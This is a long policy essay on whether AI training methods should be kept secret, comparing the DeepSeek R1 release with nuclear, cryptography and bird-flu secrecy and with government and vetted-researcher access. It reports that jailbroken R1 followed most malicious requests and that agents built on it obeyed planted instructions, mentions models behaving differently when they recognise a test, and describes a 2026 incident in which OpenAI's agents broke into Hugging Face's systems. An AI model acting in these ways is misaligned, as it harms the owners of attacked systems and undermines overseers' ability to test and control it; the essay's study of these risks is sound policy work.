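The case therefore supports the critics of secrecy on research, with one qualification. Outsiders needed the recipe to learn why training has its effects, but a visible chain of thought was enough to measure how a finished model behaves. Several of the most useful results came from studying imitations of R1 built on models at most a twentieth of its size. Researchers were still using the published methods in 2026. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026), for example, trains models with DAPO and a simple right-or-wrong reward. Public methods give laboratories a common starting point for comparing results.

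OpenAI's researchers presumably knew some of this in 2024. If so, other companies trained reasoning models for months without knowing about problems OpenAI had already seen.

### Did it make anyone more dangerous?

DeepSeek admitted that users could trick R1 into producing plans for making explosives, and that the model's better reasoning could make such plans more workable. It also acknowledged that people who downloaded R1 could remove its safeguards by further training. It rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, about the same as GPT-4o's.

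In September 2025 CAISI, an American government body, published a more critical evaluation of several DeepSeek models. With a common jailbreaking technique, an updated version of R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on it were also twelve times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department and its report had a plainly competitive tone, but the gap is too large to dismiss for that reason.

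These findings concern a finished model with weak safeguards, and they would be equally bad if DeepSeek had released the weights but kept the method secret. Moonshot published a method for Kimi k1.5 without the weights, so nobody could jailbreak their own copy. Neither DeepSeek's statement nor CAISI's evaluation identifies an attack that the published recipe made possible. The lack of an identified attack is weak evidence of safety, because investigators rarely learn how somebody trained the model behind an attack, and an improved private model would be hard to detect.

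DeepSeek says the method needs hard questions, a reliable way to check answers, and enough computing power, and expects it to work on any task that a program can check. Breaking into a computer is such a task, since a program can check whether the attack succeeded. A group with a capable open model and a collection of vulnerable software could in principle use the method to make the model better at hacking, which is a stronger reason to worry about the recipe than anything CAISI tested.

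Designing a pathogen is different because the result can only be checked in a laboratory, where each experiment takes days or weeks. R1's training included several thousand biology questions, but they were exam-style multiple-choice questions. The recipe probably helped attackers more in computing than in biology, and even in computing it helped programmers find and fix their own mistakes at least as much as it helped attackers.

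### If nobody had published

Whether DeepSeek's openness did much harm depends on what would have happened without it, which cannot be observed. It seems unlikely that the method would have stayed secret for long if DeepSeek had kept quiet. Moonshot published in the same week, Alibaba had a working model, Google had released one of its own in December, and Ai2 had already described the central idea. By January, keeping the method secret would have required silence from at least half a dozen groups with different interests and governments.

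The case for secrecy is stronger if it includes hiding that a capability exists. If OpenAI had not announced o1, its competitors might have spent longer on approaches that didn't work, such as the tree search that DeepSeek abandoned. But OpenAI could not sell the model without showing what it could do, and companies that want revenue from a capability usually face the same constraint. The o1 case suggests that knowing a capability exists may be the most valuable clue for competitors. OpenAI could have withheld that clue only by keeping o1 for internal use, which would have increased the danger of concentrated power and left governments uninformed for longer.

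DeepSeek released the weights and the recipe on the same day, so it is also hard to tell which of them caused what followed. The comparison at 32 billion parameters suggests that the weights helped small groups more than the recipe did. The recipe may have mattered more to large developers, who wanted to build models better than R1 and could not do that by copying it. Open-weight models were still only about four months behind the best closed ones in 2026, and both disclosures probably contributed to that, along with competition.

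The result might not carry over to a method that is dangerous in itself. Reasoning was a general capability with an enormous market, and dozens of well-funded teams were looking for it. Fewer people would independently discover a technique that mainly helped make weapons, and most of those who did would have no commercial reason to publish it, so it could stay secret much longer. R1 is therefore good evidence against hiding methods for the sake of safety only when those methods are broadly useful.

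GPT-6 Astra may provide a second case, because OpenAI has not explained its reported recurrent design. If competitors need as long as they did after o1, they will have something comparable in January 2027. They may need longer this time, because such a design probably has to be built in during pretraining, which costs far more than the post-training that turned V3 into R1.

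## Earlier attempts to restrict knowledge: nuclear physics, cryptography, pathogens

The o1 episode is a poor guide to knowledge that is dangerous in itself. Governments and scientists have tried to restrict that kind of knowledge before, about atomic bombs, cryptography and a strain of bird flu. A government may go on guarding an idea for years after other people already have it.

### The atomic bomb

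During the Second World War the American government built the first atomic bombs in the Manhattan Project. It kept secret the designs, the factories that made the explosive material and the project itself. Kokotajlo points out that it hid the project better from Congress than from the Soviet government. Congress extended the secrecy into peacetime with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. *A tale of openness and secrecy*, by the historian Alex Wellerstein (2012), explains that the Act gave a new commission power over "restricted data", which meant all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that explodes) or generating power from it, unless the government had declassified them. The Act left unclear whether this covered ideas that private citizens had worked out for themselves. According to *Liminal 1946* (2013), the worst offences carried death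 or life imprisonment.

The government also published a good deal. Three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, it released a technical history of the bomb project by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. Smyth thought citizens needed the facts to judge policy. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted a clear limit on what its former staff could say. *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes how the censors treated the chapter on Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. They let through the basic nuclear physics but cut the metallurgy and much of the chemistry, because an average scientist without special materials would find that work extremely difficult. They also cut the solutions to bomb design, so the published chapter was broadly limited to what outsiders could easily discover.

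People still disagree about how much the government gave away in the Smyth Report. Critics at the time objected that knowing which methods had worked was the most useful thing for a rival, since anyone who started in the right direction would eventually work out the details. *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup* (Graham, 2025) argues that the book instead misled foreign governments by concentrating on physics when the real difficulty was engineering. The Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel replied in *Smyth’s Report Drew Secrecy Lines and Was Not Misinformation* that the book was accurate, and that other countries found it useful for teaching but had to fill in the details themselves.

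Von Hippel's argument is stronger, because Soviet readers clearly knew the book had gaps and studied it closely. The Army's first edition mentioned an unforeseen effect that had nearly stopped the reactors from making plutonium. Somebody deleted that sentence from the Princeton University Press edition a month later, but Soviet translators compared the two editions and included it in the Russian one.

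### Spies, seminars and uranium

The Nagasaki bomb worked by implosion. Explosives squeezed a ball of plutonium from all sides until it was dense enough for a runaway chain reaction. The American government kept this idea secret until 1951, but the Soviet Union had a detailed description in 1945. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet programme, explains that the physicist Klaus Fuchs supplied it from Los Alamos. Fuchs also passed on data about plutonium that Soviet scientists could not measure because they had no plutonium. Their first bomb, tested in August 1949, copied the American design.

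Some Americans worked out implosion without any spying. In the autumn of 1945, nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania held seminars on how the bomb worked. They had spent the war on radar, and none was an expert in the subject. They used prewar papers and Smyth's book, and by the following year they had a draft textbook that described implosion in simple terms. An official accused them of having seen secret reports, and one of them replied that "implosion" was in the dictionary.

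Wellerstein recounts that the head of Los Alamos wanted the War Department to make no comment, warning that if the censors asked for precise deletions, they would show the authors which guesses were right. Groves insisted on cutting the section anyway, and the authors agreed. A company that asked an outside researcher not to publish a training method would have the same difficulty, since the request would suggest that the method worked.

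The Soviet Union had the design in 1945 but took four more years to build a bomb, and it spent much of that time obtaining materials. In August 1945 its leaders did not know where they would get enough uranium. By 1951 more than 600,000 people worked on the programme, about half of them looking for uranium or mining it. Soviet investigators found 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany, which Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific director, thought saved a year on the first experimental reactor. Later the programme had to shut down its first plutonium production reactor for a year.

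The spies saved time, but nobody knows exactly how much. Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) summarised Holloway's view as a saving of months or even years. Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* suggested that without intelligence the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952. On that estimate, perfect secrecy about the design would have lengthened the Soviet delay from four years to six or seven. The historian Michael Gordin has questioned whether the spies saved any time at all, because Soviet scientists checked the stolen information so laboriously. Either way, the work of mining uranium and building up industry probably caused more of the delay than secrecy did.

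Controls on knowledge and on materials also affected each other. The stolen implosion design let the Soviet Union build a bomb with plutonium. A simpler design fires one piece of highly enriched uranium into another, but the Soviet Union had no highly enriched uranium until 1951. The leak made that shortage matter less. Similarly, a leaked method for more efficient training would be most useful to a developer short of chips.

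American analysts overestimated how much a shortage of uranium would delay the Soviet bomb. Steury (2005) recounts in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* that the CIA thought mid-1953 the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, and repeated this estimate five days before the first Soviet test. The United States and Britain had secured the best foreign ore and restricted exports of equipment. Analysts trusted prewar geological surveys over reports that one German factory was making 30 tons of purified calcium a month, enough to produce perhaps 60 tons of uranium metal. They also did not properly account for espionage, published information or the advantage of knowing that a bomb would work. Officials who use chip controls to estimate how far behind a rival is could make similar mistakes.

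### Who nuclear secrecy kept out, and its cost

Secrecy alone has probably kept few countries from getting the bomb. In an interview with Susan D'Agostino (2021) for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Wellerstein said that written information rarely explains why a country succeeded or failed, and that cost, politics, treaties and sabotage usually matter more. He thought it reasonable to argue that secrecy might slow a country down and give diplomacy more time, but said that evidence for this is hard to find.

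Designing a crude bomb is not the main obstacle for a terrorist group either. A PBS guide to nuclear weapons describes simple weapons as easy to design and make for anyone with enough fissile material, and the difficulty of getting that material as a major defence. In the 1960s, the Lawrence Livermore laboratory asked young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources, and they produced a credible implosion design. In *Open-Source Nukes*, Muth (2025) argues that the most important safeguard is custody of scarce fissile material, rather than secrecy about how to build a weapon, though he calls this a minority view. Even if he is right, withholding designs may still be worthwhile, because a group that obtained material would need more time to use it.

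Some of the harm from secrecy fell on scientists. The Pennsylvania physicists submitted their book in early 1946 but did not publish it until late 1948, when it was out of date. One of them, a former student, later had to defend his part in the book at a security hearing. In 1979 the government briefly stopped a magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case. The author, Howard Morland, had no access to secret files. Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* raises the possibility that the government confirmed the secret by trying to suppress it.

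Secrecy also did political harm. Wellerstein told D'Agostino that officials find it hard to release anything because the benefit of releasing one small fact is usually modest, while the worst case is terrible and the release can't be undone, so it is always reasonable to wait. Thousands of such decisions left a few people settling the size of the nuclear arsenal with little public debate. Alexandra Hall, in *Is Nuclear Secrecy Worth the Costs?*, reports that Wellerstein sees a "group think bubble" in nuclear policy. He also thinks people inside the system are poor at knowing what is already public. AI companies may have the same problem, although OpenAI reportedly made the opposite mistake with o1 and thought its rivals knew more than they did.

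Some AI methods resemble implosion in that the central idea is short and capable outsiders may reach it from published work, but making it work at scale is expensive. The main difference is materials. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI has no equivalent of plutonium or enriched uranium, because people smuggle chips, and better algorithms reduce the number needed. This claim is too strong for frontier pretraining, where chips remain a serious obstacle, but largely right for cheap methods of improving a downloaded model. For those methods, secrecy would have to provide most of the delay that the need for enriched uranium once provided.

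The same commentary notes that even an old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while AI becomes more useful gradually. A rival that gets a training method a year late may still have a useful system in the meantime. The Manhattan Project also belonged to one government with no customers, whereas AI methods belong to competing companies that need to show what their products can do.

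### Codes and voluntary review

The American government tried to restrict cryptography research that it did not own. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. The next year, three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found a practical way to do it, now called RSA. These discoveries worried the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, because foreign governments might adopt codes that it could not read.

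Mitchel Wallerstein's *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982) describes how an NSA employee warned the organisers of a symposium planned for 1977 that presenting papers on cryptography might break arms export rules. The researchers presented their work anyway. The NSA also briefly put secrecy orders on some private inventions. In 1981 the NSA and researchers settled on a voluntary system under which researchers could send the agency their papers before publication. The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) says the agreement let the agency review manuscripts and negotiate changes.

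Admiral Bobby Inman, who had pushed for the system as head of the NSA, warned scientists that the alternative was legislation, which would probably be more restrictive. In *What price security*, Dale Corson quotes a January 1982 speech in which Inman called a workable and just balance between research and security "quite difficult" to find. Corson, a former president of Cornell University, chaired the National Academies panel that looked for such a balance.

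The National Academies panel concluded that voluntary review was unlikely to suit other fields. It wanted no restrictions on university research unless the technology met four conditions. The technology had to be moving quickly from basic science to application. It had to have a direct military use, or be dual-use and involve production techniques. Transferring it had to give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term. Finally, the only sources of the knowledge had to be the United States and any friendly countries that also guarded it. With China in place of the Soviet Union, an important AI training method might well meet the first three conditions. It would fail the fourth if Chinese laboratories had found it too, as DeepSeek and Moonshot had found ways to train reasoning models by January 2025.

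In 1985 President Reagan adopted a simpler rule in directive NSDD-189. The government would leave the products of fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible, and would classify work where national security required control. The directive defined fundamental research as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, unlike proprietary research. A company's secret training recipe is therefore not the kind of research it was meant to protect.

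### How long the codes stayed secret

Voluntary review did little to restrict access to cryptography research, because researchers could ignore the process and those abroad had no reason to take part. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, a law-journal article, argued that the system had failed and that Congress should legislate.

Agencies had more success with discoveries made by their own staff or close partners. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British agency GCHQ, found the equivalent of RSA in 1973. GCHQ did not acknowledge this until 1997, but outside researchers found the method themselves about four years after Cocks. A powerful way to attack codes, now called differential cryptanalysis, stayed secret for longer. IBM's designers knew of it in 1974 and kept quiet at the NSA's request, and Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published it independently in 1990.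 Few academics worked on codes in the 1970s, which probably helps explain the 16-year gap, whereas far more people are now looking for better AI methods.

Open research later improved security. Diffie and Hellman warned in 1977 that the American encryption standard's keys were too short. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, confirmed this by building a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in 56 hours. The government chose a replacement through an open competition, and public-key methods now protect online banking and software updates. The NSA presumably lost access to some foreign messages as a result, but outsiders cannot tell how many.

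Restrictions on products also did harm. In the 1990s, American export rules made companies weaken the encryption they sold abroad. Many websites still supported this weaker encryption in 2015, when researchers showed that attackers could force connections to use it and then decrypt the traffic.

Like encryption methods, AI methods are compact ideas that independent groups discover and anyone can implement in software. But stronger encryption mainly protects its user, so the success of open cryptography is better evidence for publishing AI safeguards than for publishing methods that make AI more capable.

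### The bird flu papers

After the terrorist attacks of 2001, the debate moved to biology. The Congressional Research Service's *Balancing Scientific Publication and National Security Concerns* (2003) reported that policymakers had begun to question the publication of results that terrorists might use. The hardest case came in 2011 and involved H5N1 bird flu, which had killed more than half of the several hundred people with confirmed infections but very rarely spread between people. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each made a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do.

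That December, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government, recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the general conclusions but leave out details that would let somebody repeat the experiments. The board had never recommended this before and had no power to enforce it. *Science* wanted a plan for giving the missing details to responsible scientists who needed them. People who tracked the virus in poultry, for instance, wanted to know which mutations to look for.

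Officials could not find a workable way to share the withheld details with only selected recipients. Somebody would have had to decide who qualified, then trust people in many countries to keep the details secret. American export rules exempted openly published research, but sending withheld details abroad might have required licences. Countries that had supplied virus samples also expected to share in the results. In February 2012, a meeting at the World Health Organization concluded that nobody could set up such a system quickly. The participants preferred publishing the full papers later to publishing partial versions immediately.

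The advisory board met again in March, after both teams had revised their papers and the board had heard more about the risks and benefits. It backed publishing Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The Dutch government required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before publication. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, about four and a half months after the board's first recommendation, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, about six months after it.

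The delay kept the details from most scientists, but nobody has shown that it stopped an attacker. Flu researchers also agreed in January 2012 to pause this type of experiment for 60 days, and the pause lasted a year. They lost research time, but governments got a chance to review the safety of the experiments, which could cause an outbreak by accident even if nobody published the results.

The flu case resembles AI methods in that the sensitive details were brief and two teams reached similar results at about the same time. But using those details required live virus, a suitable laboratory and skilled virologists, while applying a leaked post-training method may require only rented chips and a downloaded model. The flu researchers also wanted to publish, whereas AI companies usually have commercial reasons not to.

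A company that wanted to share a secret method with selected researchers would already control the information and could require them to sign contracts. It would still have to decide whom to trust and whether it could legally send the method abroad. In 2012 officials had to answer those questions while two finished papers were awaiting publication. AI companies and governments could largely settle them before they have a dangerous method to share.

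## Sharing know-how with governments

A government that knew about a secret training method could write better rules, help guard the method, or prepare for what it makes possible. But most Western laws and agreements concern finished models and safety procedures. The European Union has gone furthest in requiring companies to explain how they trained a model.

### What the European Union can demand

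The AI Act makes developers of general-purpose models document how they built them. In a legal analysis, Margoni and King (2026) describe the result as tiered transparency. The authorities can see the most, companies that build products on the model see less, and the public gets a summary of the training data.

Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which includes a *Model Documentation Form*. A company uses about 400 words to describe the main stages of training, the techniques, the key design choices and what it designed the model to optimise for, and another 200 to explain how and why it made those choices. The recommended length for the description of the architecture is 20 words, and "a transformer" would be enough. The company also states how much computing power it used for training and how much the model needs to perform a standard task.

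The form's sample answer describes a model that learns to predict the next word and then trains on human preferences. A competitor would learn nothing from it. But 400 words is enough to reveal an important idea, since DeepSeek's formula for comparing a group of answers fits on one line. A company can give the "general description" requested and still leave such an idea out. If it reads the question about what it optimised for strictly, it should disclose whether training rewarded or penalised the chain of thought, which outside safety researchers very much want to know. A vague answer could omit that too, and officials would have to ask again.

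The company keeps the form and hands over parts of it only on request. The AI Office must state the legal basis and purpose of a request, and may ask only for what is strictly necessary for its task. Companies that build products on the model never get the description of the training process.

Developers of the riskiest models also commit in the *Code of Practice* (2025) to send the AI Office a safety report before they put a model on the market. The Code's detailed measures call for the report to include a high-level account of the training method. But the deadline is tied to market release, so a company may not have to report a model that it uses only internally.

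If the documents aren't enough, Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024) lets the Commission request any further information it needs to assess whether the developer is complying. A scientific panel of independent experts can ask the Commission to make such a request. Springlex's *Article 17 Conditions for granting access to the received documentation or information* gives access to the answer only to the panel members working on the case, for a limited time and through a secure channel.

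The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself, under rules set out in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). It may ask for source code, weights and the infrastructure that runs the model, up to and including "all levels of access granted to employees". The list doesn't mention training recipes. Some employees at any developer can read them, so the Commission could argue that it may read them too, and the developer could reply that access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the evaluators did, which makes it harder for the developer to learn the tests and train its next model to pass them.

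Officials have to protect what they receive. The confidentiality rule, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78*, covers trade secrets and source code. Its exceptions come from EU trade-secret law and are mainly for people who reveal wrongdoing. The Commission checks outside experts' security arrangements before appointing them, and the experts must keep the same confidentiality.

Secrets can also spread through legal proceedings. If the Commission plans to fine a developer, the developer has a right to see the evidence, which could include a competitor's documents. The developer's own staff get redacted versions. A few outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, whom the developer names in advance, can normally read the full documents, sometimes only at the Commission's premises. They must not pass on the contents, and must tell the Commission if they go to work for that developer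 or another company in the same market within three years of the investigation. These rules protect methods less well than documents, because an expert can remember a method.

### American laws and voluntary agreements

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model. They must also send the state's emergency office summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. None of these documents includes the training method. Companies may redact trade secrets from what they publish, but they must keep the full version for five years and, as far as they can without revealing the secret, describe what kind of information they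 removed and why. The risk summaries are exempt from California's public-records law.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, after amendments, follows California's law closely. Companies will have to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, while California normally allows 15 days. Neither law requires companies to explain their training methods.

The American and British testing institutes rely on agreements with companies. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first American ones in August 2024 with the body that is now CAISI. According to the public announcement, CAISI would get access to major new models before and after release and would work with the companies on testing and safety research. The announcement did not mention training recipes. Companies have sometimes shared more about their safeguards. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had told CAISI and its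 British counterpart, AISI, how its protective filters worked and what weaknesses it already knew of. This information helped the institutes attack the filters but revealed little about how to build a more capable model.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September 2026, is also voluntary. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor might need to read about training methods, but would work for the company, not the government.

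| Channel | What it covers on training methods | Who can see it | Protection for trade secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU documentation form | A general description of stages, techniques and reasons | The AI Office on request, and national authorities through it | Legal duty of confidentiality; requests limited to what is necessary |
| EU evaluation | Possibly code and anything that employees can see | The Commission and experts it appoints | The same duty, plus security checks on the experts |
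| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | No duty to explain them | The public and state officials | Companies may redact |
| Agreements with CAISI and AISI | Mainly access to models, with some details of safeguards | Institute staff | Whatever the parties agree |

### Powers to lock a method away

American law also gives the government ways to stop knowledge from spreading, though each fits a company's private AI methods badly.

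Export controls can cover technical knowledge as well as goods. If officials put a method on the control list, a company may need a licence to send it abroad. It may even need one to explain the method to a foreign employee in its own office, because the rules treat that as an export to the employee's country. This requirement could be the most disruptive part for companies with many Chinese researchers. The rules exempt published information, so they can reinforce a company's secrecy only until somebody else publishes the method.

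In 2018 the Commerce Department asked for comments on controlling broad areas of AI, including neural networks and reinforcement learning. The control it imposed in January 2020 was much narrower, covering a type of program that lets users train a neural network to find objects in satellite and aerial images. In January 2025 it added the weights of the most capable closed models, but it abandoned that rule in May, just before companies had to comply. It did not go beyond the request for comments on controlling general training methods.

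Under a 1951 law, the patent office can issue an invention secrecy order when officials think that publishing an invention described in a patent application would harm national security. The order withholds the patent and forbids the inventor to disclose the invention. It lasts a year, and the government can renew it. The inventor can claim compensation. Outsiders can find out how many orders are in force but not what most of them cover, so they can't tell whether any concern AI. The bigger gap is that the government can issue an order only when someone applies for a patent, so it can't use one against a developer that keeps its methods as trade secrets.

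Classification is limited in a different way, because the executive order that governs it covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, or that somebody produces for it. A method that an AI company develops under a defence contract may qualify, but one it funds itself for its own chatbot normally doesn't. Congress removed this limit for nuclear weapons in 1946, and it could pass a similar law for AI. Aschenbrenner's proposed government project would avoid the limit by putting the research under government control. Barnett and Scher's list of unanswered questions includes how such a project would absorb the existing companies.

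Officials may not need these powers. In June 2026 the White House got OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. A company that depends on the government for contracts, power supplies and export licences would find it hard to refuse a similar request about a method.

### What officials would gain

The best argument for sharing methods with a government is that it can compare several companies, which none of the companies can do. Developers can be poor judges of how many others already have a method, as OpenAI's reported mistake about o1 suggests. Suppose an institute held a one-page description from each of six developers. If four of them had found the same technique, the institute could see that hiding it from the public was delaying its spread very little. If only one had it, the institute could give that company's security more attention.

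Officials would have to be careful about what they disclosed, because telling a company that three competitors use its technique would reveal something about those competitors. But officials could use the count in their own decisions without telling anyone.

Governments can also offer protection. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, examined how the United States enforces security in seven areas, including the nuclear, chemical and healthcare industries, and outlined several options for AI developers. Under the strictest, Congress would create an institute in the Commerce Department that could inspect developers, have government specialists try to break into their systems, and suspend operations that failed to meet the standard. Under the mildest, the government would share threat intelligence and offer its break-in testing and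 staff vetting to companies that wanted them. The researchers rated the strictest option high on security and the mildest low, but they also expected the strictest to burden companies most. These ratings are judgements based on case studies and interviews, since nobody has tried either option on AI developers.

A government inspector can help a company protect a secret method without reading it, by checking who has access, whether the company logs that access, and whether staff leave their phones outside. A company's need for protection from Chinese intelligence is therefore a good reason to let the government examine its security, but not to hand over its methods.

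For early warning, officials also need to know whether a cheap technique could soon give downloaded models the same ability. A company could tell them this in a sentence or two while its own model was still in internal use.

### Another place to steal from

A method can leak from every government office that learns it. Suppose again that a method would leak from its company after 12 months on average, and that others would discover it independently after 12 months on average, so that it stays secret for an average of 6 months. If the company shares it with an office from which it would leak after 24 months on average, the monthly rates add up to 1/12 + 1/12 + 1/24 = 5/24, and the secret lasts 24/5 = 4.8 months. If the government also helps the company halve its own leak rate, the rates add up to 1/24 + 1/12 + 1/24 = 1/6, and the average returns to 6 months. With the security help alone, it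 would be 8 months. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why a government that offers protection shouldn't ask for the method in return.

Intelligence agencies lose secrets too. The American NSA knew of a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years and built a tool to exploit it. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April 2017, and the next month hackers used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across England.

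Officials can read about a method on the company's premises and take away only their conclusions, so a thief who breaks into the ministry finds little. This doesn't help if a spy recruits an official who has read about the method. Asking the company for less information is better protection.

### A government that wants the method for itself

The NSA could have told Microsoft about the Windows flaw, which would have made Windows computers safer, but it wanted the flaw for spying. An agency that learned of a training method for making models much better at hacking would face the same choice, and the people deciding would probably be the ones who most wanted to use the method.

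In Barnett and Scher's scenario of an American national project, the government's tasks include turning its lead in AI into a decisive advantage over other countries. Barnett and Scher also list a domestic power grab as one way the project could fail. A foreign government that had agreed to share its companies' methods with Washington would presumably want to know whether those methods would be used for either purpose.

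European law puts some limits on what officials can collect, because they have to tie each request to a particular task. A developer that thinks the Commission is collecting secrets for some other purpose can challenge it in court. An agreement between an American company and a defence agency may have no such limit, or may have one that outsiders can't check. Legal limits are also less effective during a crisis.

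In an essay for the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo thinks that the leaders of a secret project to build AGI would want to tell the president about it, even out of pure self-interest. If an employee later went public with a concern, a president who hadn't known about the project might shut it down, while one who had approved it would be inclined to see the employee as a traitor. The president couldn't judge the technical arguments about safety, and might hear from few people who could.

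That small group would have to decide, for example, whether the company's lawyers could use the system to defeat lawsuits, and whom the system should obey if the company and the government disagreed. Telling the White House would make the group slightly larger, but it would also protect the group from challenge, because the company could truthfully say it had informed the government even though almost nobody in the government would be able to object.

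Kokotajlo's remedies mostly concern the public. He wants chief executives to promise not to build AGI in secret. Once their systems reach an agreed score on certain tests, companies would publish their best internal results, and employees could publicly criticise the safety case without asking permission. Companies could do all of this without disclosing a training method. He expects them to resist, and a chief executive could easily break a promise when nobody outside can see what the company has built, which is a reason to give somebody outside the executive branch the right to inspect it.

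### Institute, intelligence agency or legislature

A technical institute, an intelligence or defence agency, and a legislature with security-cleared staff would each reduce a different cost of secrecy.

| Recipient | What improves | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Technical institute | Officials write rules and warnings with some knowledge of what companies can do | Few staff; ministers can still overrule or ignore it; voluntary access can end |
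| Intelligence or defence agency | Better protection from foreign spies | Hospitals, researchers and the public learn little; the state gains power |
| Legislature with cleared staff | Executives and ministers can't decide entirely alone | Little technical skill; most outsiders still can't examine the method |

The institute is the best choice for writing rules and warning defenders. It can test a model with a description of its training at hand, and it has civilian contacts in power companies and hospitals. The EU's AI Office has the legal powers for this but is short of staff. The Commission can appoint outside experts and may keep a standing list of them. But it has to consider whether an expert has had contracts with a developer over at least the past 12 months, and many people who know how to train a frontier model have worked for a developer. It may often have to choose between a more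 independent expert and one who would notice what the company had left out. CAISI and AISI have more experience of testing, but a company that dislikes a result can give them less access to its next model.

An intelligence agency is a sensible place to send a company's security plans because it already has secure buildings, cleared staff and information about foreign spies. Sending it the company's methods is a bad idea, unless a method is so specifically useful for weapons that almost nobody should see it. The agency's staff would tend to classify what they learned, so a local water company would hear about a threat late or not at all. They would also be the most tempted to use a method instead of warning people about it.

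A legislature is the only one of these recipients that doesn't answer to the head of government, at least in the United States. Both houses of Congress have had intelligence committees with cleared staff since the 1970s. Their record is mixed, partly because they depend on the agencies they oversee for information, and they would depend on AI companies in the same way. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and its members would struggle to question a company's chief scientist about reinforcement learning. Sharing know-how with more people would also lead to more leaks, some of them for party advantage.

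Still, a committee would need to know only what the best internal systems could do, how many companies had something similar, who had authority to use them, and whether any of the company's own safety staff had objected. This information fits in a short memo and is of little help to anyone who wants to train a model, so a government that withheld it could hardly claim to be protecting a training method.

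## Giving vetted researchers access

A company can also show its secrets to selected outside researchers, who usually have more time and technical skill than officials. Somebody has to decide who chooses the researchers, what they see, where they work, what they may publish, who can stop them publishing and who pays. To tell the public how the company trained a model, researchers need to see more than the finished model, such as the training code. They also need to be free to publish without permission, because otherwise they may improve the company's work without telling the public anything.

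### From structured access to embedded evaluators

In a 2022 paper, AI governance researcher Toby Shevlane described an approach he called structured access. The developer keeps an AI system on its own computers and lets people use it, usually over the internet. The developer can then restrict what users do and stop them from copying or altering the system. This lets people use the system without getting the information needed to build it.

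Vetted access suits models much better than methods, since anyone who studies a method will remember it. A company that wants outsiders to examine its methods has to find people it trusts and, in practice, bring them on site.

Until 2026, outside testers mostly got a form of structured access. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI gave them three weeks at most, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). The deepest access was to versions without safety filters or without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) adds that some testers could read the raw chain of thought. Testers signed non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviewed and approved their publications. It offered all of them payment, which some declined, and said payment never depended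 on the results. The contract excerpts OpenAI published made the contract's own terms confidential, so testers might not have been free to explain the limits on their work.

OpenAI let outsiders review one training method. Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss, it fine-tuned a version to be as dangerous as possible in areas such as biology and hacking, to find out what a criminal could achieve. Few outsiders had the equipment to repeat this, so OpenAI spent several weeks showing assessors its approach and results. They recommended changes, and OpenAI recorded which it adopted and why it rejected the others.

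Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model misses too much. A model can do damage inside the company long before release, and the risk depends partly on how well the company monitors it. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo's main example was the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Apollo thought the problem had arisen too early in development for a test of the final model to catch it.

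OpenAI let three researchers investigate that incident from inside, two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and one from Redwood Research. They had two days on site at first, then OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). That is at most 18 working days between them. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

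### What Anthropic and OpenAI have delivered

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with much the same access as employees. Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

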